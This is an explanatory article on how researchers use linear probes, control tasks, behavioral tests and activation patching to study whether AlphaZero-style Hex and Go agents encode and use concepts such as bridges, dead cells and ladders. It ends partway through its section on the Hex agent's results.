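# Probes, behavioral tests and interventions on game concepts in AlphaZero-style Hex and Go agents

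## What do probes, behavioral tests and interventions measure in a game-playing network?

AlphaZero is an algorithm that learns board games by playing against itself. The AI laboratory DeepMind published it in 2017 with programs for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Each program started from random play, knowing only the rules, and went on to defeat a champion program in its game. Other researchers have since trained AlphaZero-style agents, including some for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The basic algorithm does not teach the ideas that human players teach beginners, such as the bridge in Hex or the ladder in Go. Between 2022 and 2024, several studies examined whether Hex and Go networks learn these ideas anyway.

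In this work, a concept is a property of a position that players name and that a researcher can label present or absent. Researchers can make three different claims about a concept and an agent, and each needs its own kind of experiment. The concept may be *encoded*, meaning that a simple classifier can read it from the network's activations better than a suitable control can. The agent may *act in line with it*, playing the moves that the concept requires. Or the network may *causally use* it, meaning that changing the internal signal for the concept changes the move or the evaluation in the way the concept predicts. Even the first two together do not establish the third, because a network could encode bridges and still find the right moves without using that signal.

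### The AlphaZero training loop

An AlphaZero agent consists of a neural network and a search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position on the board and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The output v is a single number, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The usual names for the two are the policy network and the value network, although in AlphaZero they are two outputs of one shared stack of layers.

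The search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), grows a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, favoring moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the policy network and a high average value in earlier simulations. When it reaches a position at the bottom of the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result enters the averages of the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the search returns π, a second set of move probabilities based on how often the simulations visited each move. The agent picks its move from π, not p.

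Training turns this into a loop. The agent plays a game against itself, choosing every move by search, and the rules supply the result z at the end. Gradient descent then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy network towards the search's choices, and the last keeps the parameters small. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, the search again improves on the network's suggestions, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind repeated the adjustment 700,000 times, with 4,096 positions each time.

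Because the policy network is trained to imitate the search, a skill can appear in the search's choices before the network has learned it. The loss has no term for concepts, so training encourages the network to form one only to the extent that it helps predict the search's moves or the game's result, which is the same for a slow win as for a quick one.

### Hex and Go

Hex is played on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, often 11 by 11. Two players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell, and stones never move or leave the board. One player owns the top and bottom edges, and the other owns the left and right. The first to connect their own two edges with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Draws are impossible because exactly one player has a winning chain on a full board, so blocking the opponent is equivalent to connecting one's own edges. The first player can always win with perfect play.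 Computers have solved every opening on boards up to 9 by 9, so researchers can check an agent against known results on those boards.

The bridge is the simplest useful pattern in Hex, and a 3×3 board is enough to show it. B marks a black stone and W a white one, and Black owns the top and bottom edges.

```
        a   b   c
  1     .   B   .
  2       .   .   W
  3         B   .   .
```

Each row sits half a cell to the right of the row above, so b2 touches b1 and c1 above it, a2 and c2 beside it, and a3 and b3 below it. Black's two stones do not touch each other, but both touch the empty cells a2 and b2. It is White's turn, but White has already lost, because if White takes one of these cells, Black takes the other and completes the chain. If the lower black stone were on c3 instead of a3, there would be no bridge, and White would win by playing b2, which threatens to reach the left edge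 at both a2 and a3.

Hex players also have terms for cells that are not worth filling. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, who can answer any opposing move there by making the cell dead.

In Go, the players place stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last of them, the whole group is removed. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Some groups loop around and join themselves, and these circular groups are a weak point of strong Go programs. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

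In a Go ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty, and the defender extends each time to gain a second. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. A stone of the defender's color in the path, called a ladder breaker, saves the group, so the right move in one corner can depend on a single stone in the opposite corner.

### Reading a concept from the activations

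When a position passes through the network, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from those numbers. The procedure, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lays it out for language models, leaves the original network frozen: the researcher runs many labeled inputs through it, stores the activations h of one layer, and fits a separate classifier to them. A linear probe has the form

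q = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and q is the probability that the concept is present. The probe classifies the concept as present when w·h + b is above zero. The weights define a direction in activation space that separates boards with the concept from boards without it. The probe's score is its accuracy on boards not used to fit it. Fitting a separate probe for each layer shows roughly where the concept is easiest to read.

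A bridge probe might return 0.95 for the small board above and 0.10 for the same board with the lower stone moved to c3. If it did as well on hundreds of new boards, its accuracy would be high.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Belinkov illustrates this with an imaginary score of 87.8, noting that probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a remedy. They probed a language model for parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. Because the random labels follow no rule, a probe can get them right only by memorizing. Selectivity is the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 on random labels, a selectivity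 of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could be achieving most of its accuracy by memorizing. Studies of game networks prefer linear probes for this reason.

The main Hex study, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), uses a different control under the same name. It keeps the true labels and scrambles the boards, sending each cell to another cell in a fixed random way. The scrambled boards hold the same information but make no sense as Hex. Selectivity is the accuracy of probes trained on the network's activations for real boards minus the accuracy of probes trained on its activations for scrambled ones. On the raw board, a linear probe should do equally well on both versions, because the scrambling only reorders its weights, so selectivity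 there is about zero by construction. Positive selectivity at a later layer must come from the network's processing, which has made real bridges easier to read than an arbitrary pattern of as many stones. This does not show that the network computes bridges as such, because it never trained on scrambled boards and some of the gap may come from layers that garble unfamiliar input.

Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the signal. The network and the probe are trained separately, on different tasks, and the probe's score would be the same if every later layer ignored the direction w. Every bridge is already present in the input, and some of that information can pass through the layers unused.

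Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can recover a property that a network's task does not require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy was 82.9 percent for a comparison network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from word representations that an earlier model had learned. In a network of the same type, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent when the word representations started out random. AlphaZero networks also start from random parameters, so Hex and Go agents do not have this source. The problem remains, though,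 because the networks with random starts still encoded properties that their task did not require.

Experiments that remove or alter the probed signal have had mixed results. In one that Belinkov describes, using a probe to adjust a language model's activations improved its subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the model used the information the probe had found. In another, researchers erased properties such as part of speech, and erasing a property that probes detected accurately did not reliably cause a large loss of performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should only generate hypotheses, for other methods to confirm. In their 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues likewise ask researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

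### Testing the move

In a behavioral test, the researcher constructs a position and records whether the agent plays as the concept requires, without altering the activations. For example, if White plays a2 on the three-by-three board, Black must answer b2, because any other move lets White take b2 and win by joining a2 to c2. This is a forced position, meaning that only the moves the concept requires avoid a loss.

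Lovering and colleagues build their tests for connecting patterns this way, on larger boards with random extra stones. Forcing the move makes a failure much harder to explain away, because an AlphaZero agent gains nothing by winning quickly. In a comfortable position, it may leave a bridge unfinished and win twenty moves later. When the researchers dropped the forcing, the agent passed the tests less often, which they attributed to longer routes to victory, not necessarily to a failure to rate the right move as winning.

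Passing a behavioral test shows that the agent can act in line with the concept in positions of that kind, but not that it uses the concept to choose its move. On the small board, b2 is the correct reply to an attack on a bridge, but it also completes Black's chain and blocks White's. An agent that followed only the rule "stop the opponent's winning connection" would therefore pass. Lovering and colleagues concede that this problem applies to all their tests, since each involves interrupting a chain that is about to win. They argue that the particular concept must still matter because pass rates differed between concepts, though they admit that the rates were similar. This is weak evidence, because patterns differ in size and in the number of correct replies they require, and a general blocking rule could produce different pass rates for that reason alone.

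The full agent chooses moves using both the network and a search. After White's a2, the search can find that b2 wins immediately using only the rules of Hex, because every simulation that tries b2 ends in victory. The full agent may therefore pass the behavioral test through search alone. Checking whether the policy network gives b2 the highest probability in the same position tests the network without search. Lovering and colleagues score the two separately, using a search of 64 nodes for the full agent. A probe also examines only the network. If it finds no bridge signal and the full agent still defends its bridges, the two results do not conflict, because the search may account for the defense.

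### Changing the activations

To learn whether a signal matters, a researcher has to change it and observe the effect. Ablation, the blunter method, overwrites some activations with zeros or with their average over many positions. Activation patching replaces them with activations from another, carefully chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching because it can vary one property while holding the rest constant, and because it tends to push the network less far from its usual states.

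The small board again supplies a pair. In the first position Black has the bridge and White, to move, is lost. In the second, the lower black stone stands on c3, and White is winning. The researcher runs the second position and stores the activations of, say, layer 5. Then the network evaluates the first position, but with the stored activations in place of its own at that layer. If m₁ and m₂ are the normal value estimates for the two positions, a convenient measure of the effect is

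E = (m_patched − m₁) / (m₂ − m₁)

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it carries the evaluation all the way to that of the other board. Replacing the whole layer transfers everything that differs between the positions. To test the probe's direction in particular, the researcher changes only the part of the activations that lies along it:

h_patched = h₁ + [(h₂ − h₁)·u] u, with u = w / ‖w‖

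If White's estimated prospects now rise as they would without the bridge, and the same happens across many such pairs, that is evidence that the network causally uses the signal. One pair is not enough, because the two boards also differ in whether Black has a stone on a3. Patching traces the effect of any difference between the inputs, which may not be the property the researcher had in mind.

An intervention is informative only where the concept predicts a different output, which also limits the choice of pair. With White's stone already on a2, Black's correct move on both boards is b2, which blocks White. A patch between those two positions could therefore leave the preferred move unchanged even in a network that relied heavily on bridges.

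The direction of the patch also matters. Putting activations from the board without the bridge into the board with it tests whether the original activations were necessary for the evaluation. The reverse patch tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose the network rates Black as winning only when one component signals the bridge and a second signals contact with the edges. Disturbing either component will change the evaluation, but restoring only one on a board that lacks both will not bring it back. If instead two components each signal the bridge and either is enough, restoring one will bring the evaluation back, but disturbing one will have no effect.

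This kind of redundancy occurs in language models, where some components take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, leaving about 30 percent visible. A small effect from an intervention is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

A positive patching result can also be misleading, because a patch can change the output as predicted even if the network does not normally use the patched direction to pass on the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when the direction is the sum of two unrelated ones. Activation along the first differs between the two inputs used for the patch but has no influence on later layers. The second influences the output but has nothing to do with the concept. This is an obvious risk with probe directions, because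 a probe is fitted to separate the labels, whether or not its direction affects the output.

Lovering and colleagues ran no interventions, and they say that their results do not link errors in recognizing a concept to errors in using it. Some researchers have patched activations in Go networks, but without running the search. An effect on p or v in such an experiment shows that the network causally uses the concept. However, the agent's move comes from π, and the search may recover the right move despite a distorted p, or average one false value with many accurate ones. To show that the agent also uses the concept, a researcher would have to apply the same change at every evaluation in the tree and then see which move the search returns.

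## How were the concepts chosen?

Probes, behavioral tests and interventions all start from a list of concepts, and a concept missing from the list cannot appear in the results. The Hex researchers took their concepts from guides for human players. In Go, one team wrote rules for patterns and collected terms from human comments, while another study covered only the ladder. The chess researchers took terms from the code of an existing chess program and added more of their own.

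### The nine Hex templates

Lovering and colleagues define a concept in Hex as "a useful template that generalizes across board configurations". A template is a pattern of stones and empty cells with a known consequence. They chose nine concepts from two guides for players, *Hex* by Matthew Seymour (2019) and David King's website *Hall of Hexagons*.

Several of the nine concepts rely on virtual connections. Two groups of stones are virtually connected if their owner can join them even when the opponent moves first and plays perfectly. The bridge is the smallest example, and its owner should not play in it until the opponent does. The guarantee applies to each connection considered alone. If two bridges share an empty cell, an opponent who plays there attacks both, and the owner can repair only one.

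An edge of the board can take the place of the second stone. A stone on the second row touches two cells of the edge row, and if both are empty, the stone is virtually connected to that edge. Lovering and colleagues counted this pattern and a larger one for a stone on the third row as a single concept.

| Concept | Pattern | What a player should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Two stones that do not touch but share two empty neighboring cells | Leave it alone, and answer an intrusion in the other cell |
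| Crescent, trapezoid, span | Three larger patterns away from the edges, with several ways to connect | Leave them alone, and answer an intrusion with a move that keeps the stones connected, often through bridges |
| Edge template | A stone near its owner's edge, with enough empty cells to guarantee the connection | Stop extending toward the edge, and answer intrusions |
| Ladder bottleneck | A formation in which the defender holds off an attacker near an edge | As defender, block every step; as attacker, do not expect to break through |
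| Ladder escape | An attacking stone that already stands in the ladder's path | As attacker, play the ladder and connect to that stone |
| Dead cell | An empty cell that cannot affect the result | Never fill it |
| Captured cell | An empty cell that one player effectively owns | Do not fill it; as owner, answer an intrusion by making the cell dead |

A ladder in Hex runs along an edge. The attacker threatens to reach the edge with every move and the defender blocks each time, so two parallel rows of stones grow across the board. The defender's row eventually becomes a winning chain unless the attacker has an escape, which is a stone already in place further along the ladder's path. Connecting to that stone gives the attacker two ways to reach the edge, and the defender can block only one.

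An empty Hex cell is dead, for example, when four consecutive neighbors around it are all black. Those four stones already form a chain, and the other two neighbors touch each other. A black stone in the cell would therefore join nothing that Black could not already join, and a white stone would link only two cells that already touch.

Lovering and colleagues call dead and captured cells negative concepts, because they mark moves to avoid, and call the other seven positive. These nine concepts are a small part of what Hex players know. Seymour sorts edge templates into 13 series and lists interior templates with up to five stones. *Hex templates*, an online collection by Peter Selinger, adds patterns from King's list and from a wiki for players. Seymour also teaches ideas with no fixed shape, such as territory, how to choose between blocks and when to move elsewhere. None of these ideas is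 among the nine, so the Hex results concern small, recognizable patterns and provide little evidence about strategic judgment.

### Exact labels and noisy ones

Researchers who build a board around a bridge know that it contains one, but they need another way to label positions from real games. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) tried two labeling methods on the same Go games. The games came from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games until 2016. They used 9,524 games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments that were typically about 14 words long.

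For four patterns, they wrote rules that a program can check from the stones:

- A *cut* is a move that stops the opponent from connecting two separate groups on the next turn. The new stone must have at least two liberties, which excludes moves that the opponent could capture at once.
- An *eye* is a connected empty region that stones of one color completely surround, with no enemy stones inside.
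- A *ladder* move fills the last liberty of the player's own group and leaves that group with exactly two. The rule leaves out trivial ladders at the edge of the board.
- A *wall* is an unbroken row or column of at least four stones of one color.

These labels record exactly whether each rule is met, but the rules do not always match the concepts. Tomlin and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the eye rule misses an eye with dead enemy stones inside it. The ladder rule does not check for a ladder breaker, so it covers both extensions that save the group and those that only prolong a losing chase. If a probe predicts this label well, that shows the network has information about liberties around one group, but not that it can tell who wins the ladder.

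For vaguer ideas, they took the 30 most common terms in the comments from an online vocabulary of Go. Sorted by subject, with rough meanings where needed, the terms are:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Local patterns and moves | *cut*, *wall*, *eye*, *me* (an eye), *ko* (a repeating capture), *atari* (a threat to capture), *pincer* (an attack on a stone approaching a corner), *hane* (a move that bends around enemy stones), *base* (the beginnings of eye space), *connected* |
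| Survival of groups | *alive*, *life* |
| Openings and sequences | *fuseki* (the opening), *joseki* (a standard local sequence), *invasion* |
| Initiative | *sente* (having it), *gote* (losing it), *tenuki* (playing elsewhere), *force* |
| Judgments | *territory*, *moyo* (a sphere of influence), *influence*, *thickness* (the strength of a group), *shape*, *aji* (possibilities left in a position), *overplay* |
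| Everyday words with a Go meaning | *point*, *up*, *down*, *reading* (calculating ahead) |

Each position is labeled by whether a term appears in the comment on it. This lets researchers test for *sente* and *influence* without defining them, but it also adds noise. Commentators discuss moves that nobody played, and they leave obvious eyes and threats unmentioned because both players can see them. The term *me* is also spelled the same as the English pronoun, so a comment can contain the word without referring to the concept. A probe may also succeed for an uninteresting reason. For example, it could predict *fuseki* fairly well just from the small number of stones on the board.

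Tomlin and colleagues also trained the same probes on 60 control words. Thirty were the most frequent words in the comments, such as *the* and *white*, and the other thirty were about as frequent as the Go terms. If Go terms are easier to predict than control words, the activations carry some information about what a Go teacher finds worth discussing. The control is imperfect because the second thirty include *defending*, *attacking* and *threat*, which also depend on the position. This probably makes the comparison stricter, since the activations of a network that represents the game should help predict these words too.

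Cuts, eyes and walls are among both the rule-based labels and the words taken from comments, but *ladder* is only among the rule-based labels. On average, probes predicted the rule-based labels far more accurately than the words, and Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of that gap to noise in the comments. A low probe score for a word is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the concept.

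The chess study has exact labels for a much longer list of concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. They wrote 116 such functions themselves. One returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, and others test whether a player is in check or can capture the enemy queen. They took the remaining functions from Stockfish 8, a version of a leading open-source chess engine that still scored positions with a handwritten formula.

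Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, explain how such a formula works in a later version of Stockfish, where they used its terms to study the engine's own neural network. Leaving aside an adjustment for the stage of the game, the evaluation of a position s is a plain sum,

E(s) = c₁(s) + c₂(s) + … + c_N(s)

in which each term scores one aspect of the position. Material adds up the values of the pieces, and imbalance gives bonuses for combinations such as a pair of bishops. Mobility counts the safe squares that a piece can move to, and space counts secure squares in the center. Further terms cover king safety, threats, passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn in their way) and the placement of each type of piece.

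Researchers can label positions automatically with Stockfish's evaluation terms, which cover ideas that chess players discuss. But the terms are approximations that programmers wrote to help an engine win. A player who calls a king unsafe may have more in mind than Stockfish's king-safety term computes. McGrath and colleagues found that the match between AlphaZero's activations and Stockfish's threats term rose early in training, then declined as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero may have come to assess threats better than the formula did, in which case the decline would reflect a limit of the label.

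One Hex label has the same problem. Whether a cell is dead depends on the whole board and is difficult to compute in general, so Lovering and colleagues used patterns in which a dead cell is easy to identify. Their label records only whether such a pattern is present, so a board without one may still contain a dead cell.

### Constructed boards and real games

For each Hex concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards of 9 by 9 cells. They placed the template at different positions and added random enemy stones. Boards without the concept had the same numbers of stones, but with the template's own stones scattered at random, so a probe could not succeed by counting stones. They also made a second version of each concept, in which chains join the template to the edges of the board. They called this version short-term because using the template then wins the game. They called the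 unconnected version long-term.

Boards with randomly scattered stones may never occur when the agent plays itself. Lovering and colleagues reply that annotated human games are also unlike the games an AlphaZero agent trains on. This is true of the chess study, which drew its positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. Still, randomly scattered stones probably look less like real play than human games do. Lovering and colleagues did vary the boards by changing who owned the template, whose turn it was and whether the opponent had already intruded. They report that only the connection to the edges made a significant difference.

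Positions from real games have a different weakness, because concepts occur together in them. A chess player who is ahead in material often also has more mobility, so a probe for one may partly detect the other. Constructed boards can separate such properties, but they can also make a concept too easy to detect. The two Hex ladder templates occur only along the edges, in few possible arrangements, and Lovering and colleagues suggest this is why probes for these templates gained little from the network's processing.

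Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, used constructed boards to study one concept, the Go ladder. The network was from Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go. Most decisions in Go balance many considerations across the board, which makes them hard to trace through a network. Du therefore looked for a narrow task with a definite rule, a strategy taken from language model research. The rule for ladders is that continuing the chase is good unless there is a ladder breaker.

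Human beginners learn ladders easily, but many Go programs have relied on separate code to work them out. KataGo, an open-source program stronger than Leela Zero, includes information about ladders in its network's input, so finding that information inside the network would prove little. Leela Zero's network receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is, so it has to work out ladders itself.

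Du built 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair contain the start of the same ladder, with Black chasing and about to move, but only one has a breaker. This close match makes the pairs suitable for activation patching. The ladder's position and length and the breaker's location vary between pairs.

Du began with a skill that Leela Zero's policy network was known to have, because the network already favored the chase more strongly when there was no breaker. Tracing that skill can show how the network uses one concept, but not how many other human concepts it uses.

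Few concepts in Go have an exact definition. An expert player commenting on Du's study warned that networks probably do not track the literal number of a group's liberties. Strong players care more about "fighting liberties", roughly the number of moves the opponent would need to capture the group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a preparatory move first. If the comment is right, a probe for the literal count could do badly on a network that tracks fighting liberties well.

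### What the lists leave out

Only two of the nine Hex concepts concern moves to avoid. None of the four Go rules does, and among the 30 Go terms only *overplay*, an overly aggressive move, comes close. Stockfish's formula subtracts points for weaknesses such as isolated pawns, but it scores positions and does not forbid moves.

This imbalance favors the agent. Guides for players are full of patterns that help to win, and training rewards an agent for winning, so we would expect any strong agent to succeed on positive concepts. But an agent that is far enough ahead can waste a move and still win, so even a strong agent may not learn to avoid pointless moves. A list with more concepts of this kind would be a harder test of whether an agent plays like a human expert.

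All these lists also start from ideas people already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes this as a bias. If M is what the machine knows and H is what humans know, a study that looks for human concepts can find only the overlap, M ∩ H, and misses what only the machine knows, M − H. McGrath and colleagues met a related limit, as their concepts mostly described the earlier layers of AlphaZero's network and left the later ones largely unexplained.

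Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts without using human labels. They compared AlphaZero's activations along strong and weak lines of play and searched for features that separated the two. They kept the features that another network could learn and that were clearer in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, then tested whether four grandmasters could learn them from example positions. This method can find concepts that no guide contains, but it represents each one as a direction in activation space, without a name or definition.

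### Language models as a source of concepts

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, published a method in October 2026 that produces concepts with explicit definitions and does not need a person to choose them. In their system, BinProp, a language model proposes a motif in the form of a short Python function that returns true or false for any position. The program then tests the motif on 200,000 chess positions that Stockfish has scored. In half of them the player to move is ahead by the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and in the other half that player is behind by as much. The measure of a motif f is

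Δ(f) = P(f is true | winning) − P(f is true | losing)

For example, the motif "ahead in material" is true in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp rejects any motif with a Δ of one point or less. If a single earlier motif already covers more than 70 percent of the winning positions where a new motif is true, the new motif replaces the earlier one if its Δ is higher and is rejected otherwise. The language model receives feedback and tries again, for 100 rounds.

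BinProp explains why one move is better than another by selecting motifs that tend to be true after the better move and false after the worse one. Press and Golubev test each motif on three kinds of unseen continuations: those that keep the advantage, those that follow the worse move, and those that begin well but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three kinds. This catches accidental differences, such as a black pawn that is on d6 in all the good examples.

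With Anthropic's model Fable 5, the average score rose from 3.1 percent when the model proposed motifs for each position to 29.6 percent with BinProp. On Go positions scored by KataGo, it rose from 15.9 to 31.4 percent. These scores are still low, since tossing a fair coin for every board would average about 35 percent. Fifteen titled chess players preferred BinProp's explanations to the simpler ones in 59.9 percent of 232 comparisons, but the 95 percent confidence interval was 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the preference could be due to chance.

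BinProp does not examine an engine's activations, and Press and Golubev do not claim that its motifs reproduce an engine's internal reasoning. The scores measure whether a motif separates good positions from bad ones. A motif could do this well even if no part of Stockfish or KataGo computed anything like it.

The motifs could still serve as labels for probes, since a program can apply them exactly to any number of real positions. However, BinProp selects motifs because they are associated with winning, and a value network is trained to predict who wins, so a probe might recover a motif partly from the network's general estimate of the result. Comparing positions with equal evaluations, some with the motif and some without, would reduce this risk.

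It is also unclear how far BinProp gets beyond human ideas. Language models learn from human writing, and most of the models in the study proposed familiar motifs such as a material lead or a pair of bishops. A few of the proposed concepts were stranger, including one that counts material only in a block of 16 central squares. The filter also favors concepts whose frequency differs between winning and losing positions. Dead cells in Hex cannot affect the result, so they should be about equally common in both, and BinProp would probably discard them.

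## What did the Hex agent encode, and could it use it to win?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 to measure how playing strength grows with computing power. Jones stopped at 9 by 9 because MoHex, a Hex program that combines search with hand-coded pattern knowledge, can play perfectly up to that size and so provides a fixed standard for comparison. Lovering and colleagues took their agents from this collection, fitted probes for the nine Hex concepts to the networks' activations, and then tested whether the agents could win when winning depended on a concept.

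### The agent

The main agent has a network with eight layers of 512 neurons and searches 64 nodes before each move. As Black, it won 92.2 percent of its games against MoHex. Hex players usually offset the first player's advantage with a swap rule, which lets the second player take over the opening stone. Jones left this rule out, so a perfect Black player would always win, and every loss as Black means the agent made a mistake.

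Lovering and colleagues repeated the main analyses on three other agents. The networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons and four layers of 512 each won 92.2 percent of games, while the one with eight layers of 256 won 77 percent. Each agent comes from a single training run. The three random seeds in each experiment varied only the test material, so the error bars do not measure how much a retrained agent might differ.

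Jones's networks also differ from DeepMind's in structure. A typical AlphaZero network is convolutional. It applies the same small filters at every point of the board, which builds in the assumption that nearby points are related. Jones used fully connected networks, which receive the board as a flat list of cells. The design doesn't specify that b2 touches b1, so the network has to learn the geometry of Hex from its games. Jones also found that the search worked best with an exploration setting of about 1/16, where earlier programs had used 2. The lower value makes the search depend less on the policy network's suggestions and more on its own results.

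Lovering and colleagues followed the agent through training by testing saved copies of the network, called checkpoints. They report 21 checkpoints in the text, but list 20 in their table and use 20 as the total elsewhere. Twenty is probably right, since Jones's schedule produced 21 checkpoints for a run that used its whole budget of computing power, and a run that reached its limit on training positions first would have had fewer.

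Jones spaced the checkpoints exponentially in computing power, and Lovering and colleagues appear to measure training progress by checkpoint number. A result "50 percent of the way through training" would therefore come from about the tenth of the 20 checkpoints, when the agent had used far less than half of its computing power. For example, if the total computing power used doubled from each checkpoint to the next, the agent would have used about 0.1 percent of its final total by the tenth.

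### What the probes could read

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues fitted one linear probe to the raw board and one to each layer, using about 2,000 boards to fit the probes and about 500 to test them. The bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span had both a long-term version and a short-term one, in which using the template wins the game. The edge template and the two ladder templates had only a short-term version, and dead and captured cells had only a long-term one.

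A linear probe should do badly on the raw board for most of these concepts, because it can only give each cell a weight and add up the weights of the occupied cells. Bridges occur all over the generated boards, and the boards without a bridge have just as many stones, so a black stone on any particular cell is weak evidence either way. A bridge depends on two stones standing in the right relation to each other with both cells between them empty. A later layer can combine cells to detect this pattern, and a linear probe can then read the result.

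By the end of training, selectivity was high for the short-term concepts and slightly lower for most of the long-term ones. Dead and captured cells scored lower than the other long-term concepts. Lovering and colleagues reported each score from the layer with the highest accuracy on the test boards. All the figures are therefore slightly too high, because the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true value. This bias is unlikely to explain a large gap between real and scrambled boards.

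The two ladder templates are an exception. Probes detected them easily, but selectivity was low because the control probes did too. Each template fits in only a few places, so a probe can detect it by giving large weights to a handful of cells, even after those cells have been moved to fixed random places. If a probe scores 98 percent on real boards and 95 on scrambled ones, selectivity is only 3 points, however well the network represents ladders. The result therefore does not show whether the network has a ladder signal of its own.

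The high short-term scores are hard to interpret because, on a short-term board, the template's owner is about to win. If scattering the template's stones also breaks the winning connection, the label "contains a bridge" nearly coincides with "this player is winning", which the value network learns to predict. Scrambling does not control for this, since it destroys the chains along with the template. Lovering and colleagues did not give their probes the policy or value outputs, but the last layers feed those outputs, so a probe there could still pick up the network's estimate of the winner.

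The long-term versions are therefore better evidence that the network encodes the templates themselves. A lone bridge among random stones is much less closely tied to the game's result, and probes still detect it better from real boards than from scrambled ones.

### Is the scrambled board a fair control?

The network's first layer stores a separate list of weights for each cell. To see what the network had learned about the board, Lovering and colleagues compared these lists by taking their dot products, a standard measure of similarity. For each cell, they checked whether the most similar cells were its neighbors on the Hex board. The match was nearly complete by the fifteenth of the 20 checkpoints. It later became exact, then slightly less accurate, with mismatches along the upper and lower edges.

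The network had thus learned from the rules and results of its own games which cells are adjacent. But this also gives probes an advantage on real boards that isn't specific to any one concept. The first layer treats the stones of a bridge as close together on a real board, but scrambling may move them far apart, and it turns bridges from different parts of the board into unrelated pairs of cells. The network need not process these pairs similarly, so a probe has less regularity to exploit.

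The control is a fair test of whether the network processes Hex-like arrangements better than arbitrary ones, but it is too easy to beat to show that the network has learned bridges in particular. For example, a network that knows the geometry of the board might also make two black stones at some fixed distance easier to read than the scrambled version of that pattern, even if the distance has no value in Hex. The pattern would then show positive selectivity without being a useful concept.

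A closer control would compare two boards on which Black's stones stand in the same places but only one contains a working bridge. For example, the researcher could add a white stone to one of the bridge's two empty cells on one board, and add a white stone elsewhere on the other so that the counts match. A probe that separated such pairs would have to use something closer to the concept of a bridge than the arrangement of Black's stones.

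Lovering and colleagues found that probe accuracy rose during training, along with the agent's playing strength. This partly answers another objection, that a probe might detect bridges even in a network with random weights. An untrained network would already give the early accuracy, so the later gain must come from learning. However, better knowledge of either bridges or adjacency could produce that gain, and the two developed over a similar period.

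There is weaker evidence of similar patterns in a later type of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) examined a program for 19-by-19 Hex that includes transformer layers, which compute how strongly each cell should draw on information from the others. In one example, a map of these strengths highlighted only the black stones needed for a winning chain. Another map appeared to trace virtual connections. The maps were selected from particular parts of the network and were not tested with a probe or control, so they suggest where to look for these concepts but do not establish that the network encodes them.

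### Where the concepts were easiest to read

Lovering and colleagues also recorded which layer gave the most accurate probe for each concept. The main agent has nine layers of activations, apparently an input layer and eight hidden layers. By the end of training, probes for long-term concepts were most accurate in the middle layers, and probes for short-term concepts were most accurate in the final ones. The smaller networks showed the same pattern, and McGrath and colleagues found broadly similar results in chess.

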